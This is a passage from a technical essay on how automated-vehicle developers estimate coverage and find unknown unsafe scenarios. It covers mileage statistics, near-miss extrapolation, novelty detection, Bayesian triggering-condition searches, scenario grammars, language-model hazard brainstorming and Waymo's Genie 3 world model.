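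All these methods count kinds, and the recorded features determine what counts as a kind. Suppose 300 of the 100,000 crossings took place on ice, but the recordings contain no measure of grip. An icy crossing then counts as the same kind as a dry one with the same speeds and distance, and the estimate stays at 0.0004. Icy crossings make up 0.3% of the recordings, more than seven times the estimated share of all unseen kinds together, yet the developers would regard them as familiar.

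If the developers add grip to the recorded features, the 300 icy crossings move into kinds of their own. If 120 of these kinds contain a single crossing, the number of kinds seen once rises to about 160 and the estimate rises to 0.0016, although the streets, the car and the 100,000 crossings are the same as before.

Pal and colleagues prove that merging kinds can only lower the estimated share of poorly covered situations. In one of their sensor datasets, describing each movement by activity alone gave 14 kinds, adding tilt gave 44, and adding intensity as well gave 78. The poorly covered share rose too. A developer who puts every crossing into one kind gets a Good–Turing estimate of 0, while one who records so much detail that no two crossings match gets an estimate of 1.

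The motorway categories have the same limit, because the network received only positions and speeds. More recordings could reveal an unfamiliar pattern of movement, but heavy rain would produce a new category only if it changed how the vehicles moved. The tag-based coverage metric of de Gelder and colleagues could show that rain was missing from the recordings, but only if rain were one of its tags.

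### Counting failures on the road

Developers can avoid choosing scenario categories by counting dangerous events instead. If a car on ordinary roads brakes when it should not, observers can record the event without knowing its cause. Random driving also samples factors nobody has listed, at roughly their natural rates, which a search over chosen parameters cannot do.

ISO 21448 illustrates the calculation with an automatic emergency brake, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* uses as its baseline. False braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Dividing the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of such collisions gives the average distance B between them. The test distance without any false braking is then

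−ln(α) × B,

where α is the largest acceptable chance that an inadequate system passes. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the distance is about 3B. For 99%, it is 4.6B. The review puts the confidence in ISO's example at 67%, which needs only 1.1B. At that level, a system exactly at the limit would pass about a third of the time.

The required distance is very long for severe accidents. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, give an average of 530,000 miles between crashes reported to the US police and about 100 million miles between fatal crashes. Showing with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers would take 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, or 300 million without a fatal one. At its late 2025 rate of two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would drive the first distance in less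 than a week and the second in nearly three years.

A car that is better than human drivers can still fail such a test. If it has half as many fatal crashes, it has a 22% chance of completing 300 million miles without one, and if it has a tenth as many, the chance is 74%. Under the rule in the review, one event ends the test. Testers cannot keep driving until the average looks acceptable, because that would give an unsafe car extra chances to pass.

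Morton and colleagues use a Bayesian method that keeps the miles already driven. They represent their belief about the crash rate as a probability distribution with two parameters, one that increases with each crash and one that increases with further testing. With no prior knowledge, the method also needs 300 million miles for 95% confidence if there are no crashes, and about 474 million in total if there is one fatal crash. Developers can shorten the test by adding knowledge from earlier vehicles, but the review found no standard way to do this and warns that a small change in the system can make that knowledge misleading.

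Most test distance yields little information about rare dangers. Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020), in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, therefore trained a program to control a simulated pedestrian and provoke failures at a crossing. The program could change the pedestrian's speed at each step, up to 10 m/s, and start the pedestrian from two positions. They calculated the share of runs in which the car met its safety requirement.

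That share does not estimate how often the car would succeed on a real street, because the program chooses harder cases as it learns and the calculation does not correct for this. The program also leaves the weather and the road surface at their defaults. The method is useful for finding failures, but it lacks the main statistical advantage of random driving.

Manufacturers often cite simulated mileage, although no criterion shows that those miles cover the relevant roads, traffic and weather (*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, 2026). *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* converts the required road distance into a number of scenarios and finds that it is still about ten times as many as developers can feasibly simulate. The calculation does not determine which scenarios developers should run.

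The 2025 review examines several ways to shorten the road test. One uses the fact that not every false braking causes a collision. If only one in 50 does, engineers can tolerate 50 times as many false brakings and cut the test distance by a factor of 50. They don't need to know why the car braked.

Engineers can also measure how often a triggering condition occurs and how often the system fails when it does. Multiplying the two gives the failure rate, and a frequent trigger takes far less driving to measure than a rare failure. Engineers can also drive on routes that are more difficult than average and correct for the added difficulty. Both approaches require them to identify what causes the difficulty, so they do little for unknown triggers. The review also found no published case that combined difficult routes on real roads with the statistical correction. It concludes that no alternative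 can fully replace field testing.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A field test that counts only collisions ignores the many near misses. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also applied to rare floods, uses these near misses. Analysts measure how close each encounter came to a collision, for example by recording the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian. They fit a probability distribution to the smallest gaps and extend it to zero, the point of collision.

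Suppose that in a million miles a car comes within 4 metres of a pedestrian 1,000 times, within 3 metres 100 times, within 2 metres 10 times and within 1 metre once. The count falls by a factor of ten with each metre closer. If the pattern continues, the car will hit a pedestrian once in 10 million miles. Confirming that rate with a collision-free test would take about 30 million miles.

According to the 2025 review, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson applied this method to recorded human driving. Their estimates agreed with accident statistics and needed significantly less driving distance than the collision-free test, but depended strongly on the chosen measure of closeness. The review describes the method as very promising but found no settled criteria for choosing the measure.

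The method needs no list of factors, since near misses can come from any cause present in the recordings, but it does require that collisions resemble near misses. A car that brakes slightly too late on damp roads will leave smaller gaps before it hits anyone. A car that sometimes fails to detect a person may show normal gaps until the first collision, and the pattern from 4 metres to 1 metre would then not predict how often the gap reaches zero.

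Several of the proposed methods use the vehicle's internal data, which can contain the same errors that lead to a crash. In the 2023 crash in San Francisco, the Cruise robotaxi ignored the back half of the bus it hit, so a gap calculated by its own software would probably have looked safe. Measuring with an outside camera or a separate sensor would reduce this problem.

### Independent drives, changing streets and new software

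The formulas treat each recording or mile as an independent draw from everything that can happen, but real drives share weather, routes and drivers. Suppose a fleet records its 100,000 crossings on 100 days, and the roads are icy on 1% of days. If the crossings were independent, the chance of missing ice would be practically zero. But all crossings on one day share the same weather, so for conditions that last all day the sample is 100 days, and the chance of missing ice is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the fleet records only from April to July, when the roads are never icy, the chance is 100%.

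Hauer and colleagues say their method assumes sufficiently diverse data, and give ten kilometres of straight motorway as an example that would not qualify. Morton and colleagues assume that testing covers the operational design domain evenly, but acknowledge that some parts are harder to test than others. Both assumptions require developers to know which differences matter. Developers can reduce the danger by driving in many places and seasons, but they cannot use the formulas to determine when they have done enough.

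Traffic also changes after the recording ends. A kind of scenario that did not yet exist, such as an encounter with an electric scooter rider, has a probability of zero in an old dataset, and no calculation on that data can correct this. The assumption of a fixed crash rate becomes doubtful when a fleet enters a new city or begins to drive in winter.

A car that leaves large gaps may invite other drivers to cut in, so a change in its software can alter how often it meets a scenario as well as how it responds. Karunakaran and colleagues note that every software change undermines the evidence from earlier miles. Developers can recover some of that evidence by replaying old recordings through the new software. The review accepts this if only the software has changed and the developers have validated the replay, but new sensors or new mounting positions require new drives.

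A recorded drive can also stop being a useful test when the driving system changes. Hauer and colleagues describe a car that changes lanes into a gap between two others and comes too close to one of them. A more cautious version of the system stays in its lane in the same traffic, so the replay no longer tests a lane change. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that replaying recorded drives generally amounts to random testing, and that each new system needs new test cases.

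If a company counts only the miles driven with its current software, its statistical limits on risk become loose. A fleet that drives two million miles a week and receives an update every four weeks covers eight million miles with each version. If no dangerous event occurs in that distance, the company can rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate above one per 2.7 million miles. Eight million miles would probably have revealed the Waymo school bus defect, which led to about one citation per 1.2 million miles, provided somebody noticed the cars passing the buses. But a defect that causes one death per 100 million miles would have a 92% chance of causing none before the next update.

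## Can driving data reveal a factor nobody recorded?

Counting the kinds of crossing in driving data cannot distinguish icy crossings from dry ones if nobody recorded the road's grip. Ice may still show up indirectly, when the car slides further than it should, a safety driver takes over, or somebody files a crash report. Engineers can search for such signs in several ways, but a person usually has to work out what caused them.

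### Flagging unfamiliar traffic

Novelty detection compares new recordings with familiar ones and flags those that differ most. One common tool is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a recording into a few numbers and then rebuilds it from them. An autoencoder trained on ordinary traffic should rebuild ordinary traffic well and unusual traffic badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests something new. An open-set classifier can also be used, which sorts recordings into known classes or marks them as belonging to none.

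In *Open-set Recognition based on the Combination of Deep Learning and Ensemble Method* (2021), Balasubramanian, Kruber and colleagues built an open-set classifier for motorway traffic. They took 4,480 scenarios from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and sorted them into seven classes, such as following another vehicle or changing lanes to the left. Each scenario consisted of ten grids spread over about two seconds. Each grid covered the surrounding 15 by 200 metres, with every cell marked as occupied, free or unknown.

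A neural network extracted features from the grids, and 200 decision trees voted on the class. The trees mostly agree on a familiar scenario but spread their votes across classes on an unfamiliar one. In a trial with handwritten digits, the trees were trained only on the digits 0 to 5. Most images of a zero then received more than 180 votes for zero, while very few images of 6 to 9 did. The program therefore rejects a scenario as unknown if its class gets too few votes.

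For the main test, the researchers withheld three of the seven classes during training and mixed them in afterwards. The classifier reached an average F-score of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a plain network that rejected anything it classified with less than 50% confidence. An F-score combines the share of a class's members that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that class that are correct. The 0.77 averages the scores for the known classes and the unknown one, and the paper doesn't report the share of unknown scenarios detected.

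When the researchers treated all seven motorway classes as known and recordings of roundabouts as unknown, the score rose to 0.93. This is an easier task because roundabouts look very different from motorways. Developers are more likely to have missed something that resembles familiar traffic, so the lower score is more relevant.

Road layouts can also be new to a system. Wurst, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty Detection and Analysis of Traffic Scenario Infrastructures in the Latent Space*, trained an autoencoder on about 70,000 top-view images of roads, teaching it to give similar compressed descriptions to roads whose lanes connect in the same way. They then treated motorways as known layouts, and rural and inner-city roads as new ones. Given a random new layout and a random known one, the version they recommend would rate the new one as more unusual 95.6% of the time,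 compared with 85.5% for a conventional autoencoder that relied on reconstruction error. The new method had an advantage in this comparison, because its training images included about 35,000 roundabouts and crossings, while the conventional autoencoder trained only on motorways.

Some later systems use more signals. In *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025) searched 100 hours of test drives on European roads. Their data for each six-second window included changes in speed, lane keeping, closeness to a collision, rain, strong sun, camera blur, and whether the road was dry, wet or covered in snow. Their program ranked a window as more unusual if it took fewer random splits of the data to separate it from the rest.

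Of the 100 windows the program ranked as most unusual, 84 matched the researchers' rules for what counts as an anomaly, such as bad lane keeping in severe rain. A simpler algorithm had 65 matches, and a random selection had 12. But the rules use the same signals as the program, so the 84 matches mainly show that the program finds what its designers already considered strange. The other 16 windows, which count as normal in the evaluation, would be a better place to look for a factor nobody had thought of.

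In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026) used a network to predict the next 2.5 seconds of a scene from 2.5 seconds of movement by a car and up to six vehicles around it. They measured how unusual each scene was by the largest prediction error. The method flagged 2,832 of 28,982 scenes from a stretch of US freeway. Of these, 388 were missed by both a rule for imminent collisions and a standard anomaly detector. In one, a vehicle drifted sideways and the driver behind braked abruptly, but the collision rule did not flag the scene. The researchers set the expected proportion of anomalies, so the number flagged doesn't show how many unusual scenes the data contained.

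All these programs look for novelty only in the signals that somebody chose to record. Lyu and colleagues used only positions and speeds, so their program does not account for rain, and neither do the motorway categories in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. The program of Le and colleagues can flag snow because their data has a column for it, but it cannot flag worn tyres, which have no column.

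Camera images can show factors that nobody has recorded as variables. *2COOOL* (2025), a workshop paper on unexpected hazards, cites research by Greer and Trivedi that used language embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers, to pick out novel driving scenes. This method might flag an electric scooter before anyone had listed scooters as a factor, but it could not flag a heavy load in the boot, because the load would not be visible in the images.

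A flagged scene may also be harmless. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) notes that machine learning has several methods for detecting unknown objects and unfamiliar inputs, but that how these methods relate to practical driving scenarios remains unexplored.

### Similar drives with different outcomes

A factor that no sensor records can still change what the car does. Engineers can therefore look for drives whose recorded parameters nearly match but whose outcomes differ. In the pedestrian example, suppose a fleet has recorded 200 crossings in which the car braked hard from about 40 km/h, with similar pedestrian speeds and step-out distances. The engineers run the same values in their simulator, where the grip is 0.8 and the car stops after 13.4 metres. They count a mismatch when the real and simulated stopping distances differ by more than two metres.

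Sensor noise will produce some mismatches. If repeated trials on a track show that this happens in 0.5% of drives, 200 drives should give one mismatch on average. The probability of six or more is

P(X ≥ 6) = 1 − Σ C(200, k) × 0.005ᵏ × 0.995²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0006,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to 5. Six mismatches are therefore strong evidence of something other than noise. Water on the road could explain them, since a car at 40 km/h needs 21.3 metres to stop at a grip of 0.4. But the simulator could also be wrong, or the recordings could be. The pattern of the mismatches helps to tell these apart.

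| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Nearly all 200 cars stop later than in the simulator | Simulator error, such as brakes that are too strong |
| All six mismatches lie at the top of the speed range | Simulator error that grows with speed |
| The six share a day, a place or a vehicle but no recorded value | Unrecorded factor |
| The mismatch vanishes when engineers measure the distance again from video | Recording error |

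Engineers can settle doubtful cases on a test track by repeating one of the six drives with the same speeds and distance, on dry, level asphalt and in a car with good tyres. If the car still stops later than in the simulator, the simulator is wrong even for the conditions it represents. If the car stops where the simulator predicts, the original drive involved some factor that is absent from the track. The engineers can then add possible factors one at a time, for example by wetting the asphalt.

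The probability of 0.0006 applies to a single group of drives. If engineers check 1,000 such groups, noise alone has a good chance of producing six mismatches in at least one of them. To keep the risk of any false alarm below 5%, they would have to ignore groups with fewer than eight mismatches. The calculation also assumes that the drives are independent, but six drives by the same car on one rainy morning are not. Engineers can still use such a cluster to decide where to look.

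The test easily misses rare factors. If 0.3% of crossings are icy and all of them end in a mismatch, ice raises the expected number of mismatches in 200 drives from 1 to only 1.6. Six or more mismatches would then occur about 0.6% of the time. In 20,000 comparable drives, ice would add about 60 mismatches to the 100 expected from noise, far more than chance would explain.

Driving data also can't reveal factors that had no chance to affect the outcome. A car that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², stops in the same distance on dry asphalt and on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, because both surfaces can provide that much braking. Poor grip shows up in the data only when cars brake hard.

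### Searching perception errors for triggering conditions

Engineers can also compare each outcome with a statistical model's prediction, without a simulator. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2021) does this for a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, to find out when the software that interprets its data misses an object.

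They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables that influence each other. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of the variables that point to it. The method has six steps:

1. Experts draw the network. In the study, an object's chance of being missed depended on whether something hid it, whether it was partly out of view, and reflections. Weather acted through the road's condition and the lighting.
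2. A program fills in the tables from 80% of the data.
3. For each object in the other 20%, the program looks up how probable the outcome was. A miss is improbable, for example, if the object was in plain sight. The object counts as surprising if at most about 5% of the training data was as improbable or more so.
4. The program flags every scene in which more than 5% of the objects are surprising.
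5. Experts examine the flagged scenes and suggest conditions that the network lacks.
6. The researchers add a suggested condition to the network and repeat the test. If the program now flags fewer scenes, the condition explains some of the surprises.

The data came from a car with four lidars, driven mostly on European motorways. The paper describes about 20,000 data instances, but its counts for motorways and cities add up to 200,508, of which only 863 came from cities. On average, the program flagged 3.7% of the test scenes, few enough for two experts to examine.

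In one run, the experts looked at 62 scenes flagged for missed objects and saw a possible new condition in 33 of them. They named ten candidates, most often traffic density and vehicle dimensions, with 20 occurrences each. The researchers tested three candidates, and tested traffic density in three places in the network.

| Added condition | Variable it might affect | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
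|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | Missed objects | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density | Hidden objects | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density | Reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Motorway or city | Missed objects | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Parked, stopped or moving | Missed objects | +29.0% | Rejected |

The one condition they accepted, traffic density, was unsurprising because Adee and colleagues use it in their introduction as an example of something experts might overlook. They could test it because the recordings were already labeled for it, so the method found a factor that was in the data but missing from the model. Other candidates, such as cars loaded on a trailer, had no labels, so they were not tested. Eight occurrences were errors in the reference labels, so here too the engineers had to separate missing factors from faulty measurements.

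Adee and colleagues acknowledge that traffic density might stand in for a third variable that nobody has identified. They also assume that the training data contains no rare scenes while the test data does, which a random split cannot guarantee. If a condition affects both parts equally, the tables already partly reflect its effect, so it is less surprising in the test data. For example, a lidar whose cover was slightly dirty throughout the recordings would appear to be a lidar that misses more objects.

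A condition that makes a lidar miss objects doesn't necessarily make the car dangerous. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out that a detector's results do not classify scenarios, because tracking, combining data from several sensors and motion planning all come between the detector and any hazardous behaviour. A car may still be tracking a vehicle that its lidar has just missed. Engineers therefore have to trace the new condition through the rest of the system before calling a scenario unsafe.

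### Crash reports, disengagements and shadow mode

Crash investigators can look beyond the signals in a log by interviewing people, photographing the street and reading the software's internal records. Investigations and company reviews traced the Tempe event to software that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, the Austin event to a remote assistant's wrong answer, and the San Francisco event to too many simultaneous help requests from cars. A program that searched recorded traffic for unusual scenes would probably have missed all three causes.

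Crashes are rare, so developers also study disengagements, in which the software hands back control or a safety driver takes over. Disengagements are much more common and include cases in which nothing went wrong afterwards. But drivers take over only when they notice something, and their reports can be as vague as crash reports. For example, a driver might report that the car braked late but not that the road was wet.

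In shadow mode, a person drives while the automated system runs without controlling the car, and engineers compare what the system would have done with what the driver did. Suppose drivers slow to 30 km/h under a certain bridge on a few winter mornings, while the system would have continued at 50. The drivers may know that ice forms there. Engineers would see a disagreement that no recorded value explains, even though grip is not a parameter and nobody has crashed. Koopman would have produced a similar disagreement when he slowed down for the dog on an invisible leash.

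Shadow mode finds nothing if the driver and the system make the same mistake, for example if neither expects the ice. It also produces many disagreements that don't matter, because drivers get distracted or are in a hurry. Because the system never carries out its plan, engineers have to simulate what would have followed, and a simulator with the grip fixed at 0.8 would show the car passing safely under the bridge.

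Many developers should collect this kind of driving data anyway, since ISO 21448 recommends fleet tests. Outsiders cannot count how many new factors the data has revealed, because companies rarely publish their lists of factors.

Companies can also check their logs against a list of driving behaviours and conditions. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes labelling each segment of a fleet's log with one of 21 behaviours and the conditions at the time. The labels would show which listed behaviours and conditions the fleet has not yet met, but a behaviour outside the 21 would have no label.

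### From an odd case to a parameter

An odd case becomes useful for testing once somebody has named what was odd about it and found a way to measure it. People still do this by interpretation. Lyu and colleagues used a computer to sort their unusual scenes into four clusters by the size of the prediction errors. The clustering did not identify what the drivers had been doing, so the researchers looked at the average errors in each cluster and gave the clusters names such as "abrupt lateral maneuver".

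The name chosen for the new parameter affects what later tests will cover. Suppose an engineer watches video of the six mismatched drives and sees rain in all of them. If the new parameter is "rain", the tests will miss a burst water main, black ice and diesel on the road. If it is "standing water", they will miss the ice and the diesel. If it is "grip", they can cover all of these, but a car can't easily measure grip unless it brakes or steers hard. The engineer needs to know why rain lengthens the stopping distance to see that grip is the better parameter.

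The engineer can also pick the wrong factor. A property present in half of all drives has a 1 in 64 chance of being present in all six mismatched ones. If the engineer considers 100 such properties, from the colour of the nearest car to the day of the week, one or two will probably fit by coincidence. The engineer therefore has to test the new factor on different drives, or on a track where only that factor changes.

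Adee and colleagues' program flagged 62 scenes for missed objects, and in 29 of them the experts could not identify a new condition. The researchers treat these 29 scenes as random occurrences but add that a condition might still have been present. The experts could not have found a condition by looking at the scene if it left no visible trace, which might be true of an overheated sensor.

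## Can scenarios be generated outside the chosen parameters?

Engineers who search fleet data for an unsuspected factor have to wait until a car meets it. A program that generates scenarios could produce the dangerous situation first, and several such programs are said to find unknown unsafe scenarios. One can test this claim by asking why a scenario was unknown. Zhang and colleagues allow for two causes, a new combination of known factors or a factor nobody had listed. Only the second kind of scenario lies outside the parameters a team has chosen.

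### What counts as unknown

In their review of 159 articles, Birkemeyer and colleagues counted a scenario as known if it came from a real observation, an existing database or an expert's design, and as unknown otherwise. They add that no objective definition exists, because a manufacturer and a testing body may each have their own database of known scenarios.

| Technique | How it produces a concrete scenario | Result under this rule |
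|---|---|---|
| Data-driven | Rebuilds a recorded drive, or varies its parameters | Known if rebuilt; can be unknown if varied |
| Optimisation | Searches a logical scenario for the most critical values | Known or unknown |
| Combinational | Splits scenarios into blocks and recombines them | Known or unknown |
| Expert-based | Uses traffic rules and human judgement | Known |

By this rule, a car at 37 km/h, a pedestrian at 3.5 km/h and a step-out distance of 41 metres form an unknown scenario unless somebody has recorded or designed that exact case. Most of the 10,044 scenarios in the pedestrian example, all of which take place on a dry street, would have been unknown when the testers set their three ranges.

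### Every route through an intersection

Siemens sells a method called Critical Scenario Creation. Its product manager, Martijn Schut, told Autonomous Vehicle International that testers usually take a known safe scenario and change the behaviour of the actors in it, whereas his company starts from a place and considers all possible routes of all possible actors. A Siemens patent, *Generating unknown-unsafe scenarios, improving automated vehicles, and computer system*, sets out a method of this kind:

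1. Engineers choose a location, a weather condition and a lighting condition. They record traffic there with drones, roadside sensors or vehicles, and import it into a simulator.
2. They mark the gates where road users enter and leave, and link each entrance to the exits a road user could reach. The recordings supply a distribution of speeds, accelerations and curves for each movement.
3. They choose how many road users take part and of what types, and a program generates a large number of scenarios.
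4. An optimisation program scores the scenarios and discards those below a threshold. It keeps local peaks as well as the highest score, so that one spectacular conflict doesn't crowd out the others.

The patent's drawing has four entrances and four exits. If every entrance connected to every exit, there would be 16 routes, and three road users could combine them in 4,096 ways, even before varying their speeds. Nobody would list all of these by hand, so the search may well find a conflict that its users had never considered.

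The score is the weak point of the patent's method. The patent starts from the usual meaning of "unknown", a scenario the designer did not foresee, but a program cannot measure what a designer foresaw. The score instead measures how abruptly the time to collision changes. Time to collision is the time left before two vehicles would collide if both kept their course and speed.

Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s is 50 metres behind another travelling at 20 m/s, so the time to collision is 10 seconds. If the leading car brakes at 6 m/s², the time to collision falls to 3.8 seconds over the next second. If it instead swerves out of the lane and reveals a stationary vehicle 70 metres ahead of the following car, the time to collision drops to 2.8 seconds between one sensor reading and the next. The patent classes heavy braking as known and unsafe, and the sudden lane change as unknown and unsafe.

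This is a reasonable measure of how unexpected a situation is for the car, but the car's designers can already be familiar with such a situation. One of the patent's examples is a pedestrian who walks out from behind parked vehicles.

The score is also the same on a dry street as on a wet one. When a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, the time to collision immediately becomes 2.2 seconds, whatever the grip. The patent suggests engineers could apply the same idea to the road surface and score the sudden onset of black ice or fog. But a street that has been wet since the morning does not change, so it would score nothing. The patent's claims also cover only the time to collision, and the engineers have already fixed the weather in step 1.

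Singh, van Hassel and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Approach for Creation of SOTIF's Unknown Unsafe Scenarios*, use similar steps with a different score, and tried the method on one intersection. They combine a measure of criticality with a proprietary measure of unexpectedness, and multiply by the scenario's probability under the recorded distributions. Multiplying by probability helps a team with limited time repair the likelier failures first, but it also favours scenarios close to what the recordings contain. A manoeuvre outside the fitted distributions gets a probability of zero, and a property that nobody recorded has no distribution. Because the measure of unexpectedness is proprietary, outsiders cannot easily check how well it measures what engineers did not know.

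Siemens' advertising claims more than the method supports. According to its *Critical Scenario Creation framework for AV development*, the more scenarios a developer can evaluate, the smaller the impact of unknown unsafe ones. This is true of untried combinations of routes and speeds, but not of water on the road, which the program cannot include however many scenarios it generates.

### Reassembled recordings and a node for the unknown

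In *Twin Scenarios Establishment for Autonomous Vehicle Digital Twin Empowered SOTIF Assessment*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2024) extract clusters of key parameters from recorded scenarios, then redefine and reassemble them into a large number of "twin scenarios". A model-checking program then verifies that the order of events makes sense. If one recording contains low sun and another a pedestrian with a bicycle, a method like this could combine the two before any car has encountered them together. Every part still comes from a recording and from the parameters extracted from it.

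*Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles* also reports finding unknown unsafe scenarios in experiments with pedestrians crossing a road. The method runs several virtual copies of a situation from different initial states, so the scenarios it finds are new in their starting point.

*Assessing Unknown Hazards for SOTIF Based on Twin Scenarios Empowered Autonomous Driving* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds "noisy" nodes to a Bayesian network to represent causes nobody has identified. In a common form of such a node, each known cause has its own chance of producing the failure, and a leftover chance applies even when no known cause is present. Suppose glare makes a car brake late in 10% of crossings, dark clothing does so in 5%, and the leftover chance is 1%. With both glare and dark clothing, the chance of late braking is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99, or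 15.4%. With neither, it is 1%, which covers all the causes missing from the network, such as worn tyres or ice.

Such a node assigns a probability to causes missing from the list. It does not produce a runnable scenario or help an engineer decide what to fix. The probability also depends on the data, so if no crossing in the data took place on ice, ice contributes nothing to it. Hou and colleagues conclude that their model estimates the influence of unknown factors well, but they evaluated it on a virtual dataset extended with the twin-scenario algorithm. Unknown causes in real traffic may behave differently.

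### Rules that change the structure

A logical scenario has a fixed set of slots, and a second pedestrian needs a speed and a position that the three parameters of the pedestrian example have no place for. A scenario grammar removes this restriction. Like the grammar of a language, it consists of words and of rules for building larger things from smaller ones, for example:

- A street contains a group of people and may contain a parked vehicle.
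- A group is one person, or one person followed by another group.
- A person walks alone or pushes a bicycle, a pram or a suitcase.
- A parked vehicle is a van or a bus.

With at most three people, these rules produce 84 groups and 252 streets, each with its own set of parameters. Without that limit they would produce infinitely many, because the rule for groups refers to itself. The twelve factors the testers had left out included the parked van, the bicycle and the second pedestrian, and the rules produce combinations of these that nobody wrote down.

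The 252 streets contain only things the grammar has words for, so none is wet and none contains a wheelchair. The motorway ontology of Bagschik and colleagues had the same limit on a larger scale. Patel and colleagues describe a method that combines combinatorial testing with sampled parameter values, and they list its dependence on expert knowledge among the open problems.

Once somebody discovers a missing factor, a grammar can add it to every existing combination with one more rule. For example, a rule that the road is dry or wet doubles the 252 streets to 504. The simulator must still reduce grip on the wet roads, because if it only draws a puddle, the car stops as quickly as before.

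### Asking a language model

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue or answer whatever a user writes. Developers can use one in two different ways. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use it to replace the search algorithm, so it chooses throttle and brake settings for the simulated car with the automatic gearbox. Like any other algorithm that controls the same ten numbers, it cannot test a downhill road.

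Developers can also ask a language model an open question, such as what might stop a car from braking in time for a pedestrian. Its training text includes writing by tyre engineers, accident investigators and people who drive in snow, so it will very likely mention water even if nobody on the test team did. Used this way, a program can add a factor to the list that is at least new to the team. This is similar to inviting more reviewers, or working through the HAZOP guidewords with a well-read colleague.

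The length of the resulting list is a poor measure of how many new triggering conditions the model found. Suppose it proposes 100 for the pedestrian example. Forty repeat others in different words, such as "wet road" and "rain-soaked asphalt". Another 15 are invalid because they are physically impossible or describe an electronic fault, such as a short circuit in the brake controller, which falls under ISO 26262. If the engineers already had 38 of the remaining 45, only seven are new, and somebody had to read all 100 to find them. A fair comparison with human experts would give both sides the same description and the same reading time, and report all of these counts.

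The model probably has blind spots too. It was trained on the published lists of driving conditions, including the layered models that were developed from one another, so its agreement with those lists is poor evidence that they are complete. It has the least information about things nobody has written down, such as how one company's software reacts when two of its rules apply at once. General reading, for example, would not have revealed that a new prediction method would lead Waymo's cars to drive on past stopped school buses.

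### Simulators learned from video

In a conventional simulator, programmers write the objects, light and physics by hand. A generative world model instead learns from recordings to produce what a camera would see next, given what has happened so far and what the viewer does. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported that on 6 February 2026 Waymo announced such a model for driving. It is built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, which, like Waymo, belongs to Alphabet.

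Waymo argues that most simulators in the industry learn only from a company's own drives and so are limited by what those drives recorded. Genie 3 learned from a large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change what the car does, rearrange the road and the other road users, or describe a scene in words. Examples include an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the model lets the company explore situations its fleet never observed.

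An engineer can only prompt a video model for things they have already thought of, such as an elephant. In this respect, the words in a prompt work like the words in a grammar, though the vocabulary is far larger and no programmer has to build each object. But the model also fills in details the prompt leaves open, such as bystanders' clothing, reflections on the asphalt and dirt on a parked van. In a conventional simulator, these details stay at their defaults until somebody changes them. In a generated video, they can vary without anyone having listed them, much as they do in real recordings, but only as widely as the training videos and the model allow.

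Waymo also says the model can convert ordinary dashcam and phone videos into camera and lidar data as its own car would sense them. This may be the more promising way to include a factor that the chosen parameters omit, because the person who filmed a Norwegian road between snow banks did not need to regard it as a hazard. However, the videos can only add what a camera records, which excludes worn tyres and a heavy load.

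### Does the generated road behave like a road?

Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement, as The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* pointed out. Waymo's claims about realism therefore rest on its own description and selected clips.

A realistic simulation must reproduce how a car moves on snow as well as how the snow looks. Waymo's announcement covers what the sensors receive, but the company does not explain how the simulation determines the car's motion on snow. If the grip stayed at 0.8, a car at 50 km/h would stop in 19 metres on a street that looked deep in snow, and it would pass the test. Yang and colleagues had to set the snow's appearance and grip separately in their simulator.

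A similar doubt applies to generated lidar data. Standing water can reflect a laser beam away from the sensor, so a flooded street may return few points or none. Ordinary videos contain no lidar measurements. For scenes the fleet has never encountered, the model has to infer the lidar data from other scenes, and nobody has a recording to compare it with.

Engineers can still check the model on related conditions that are rare but recorded, such as heavy snow. They could keep all recordings of heavy snow out of the training data, have the model generate it, and run the same perception software on the real and generated scenes. They would then compare how often the software misses a pedestrian, and at what distance, and measure stopping distances on a test track. If the real and generated results agree for several such conditions, there is more reason to trust the model on a flood, though its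 flood scenes remain unchecked. These checks also do not show how often a car would meet a flood, because a realistic event can be extremely improbable.

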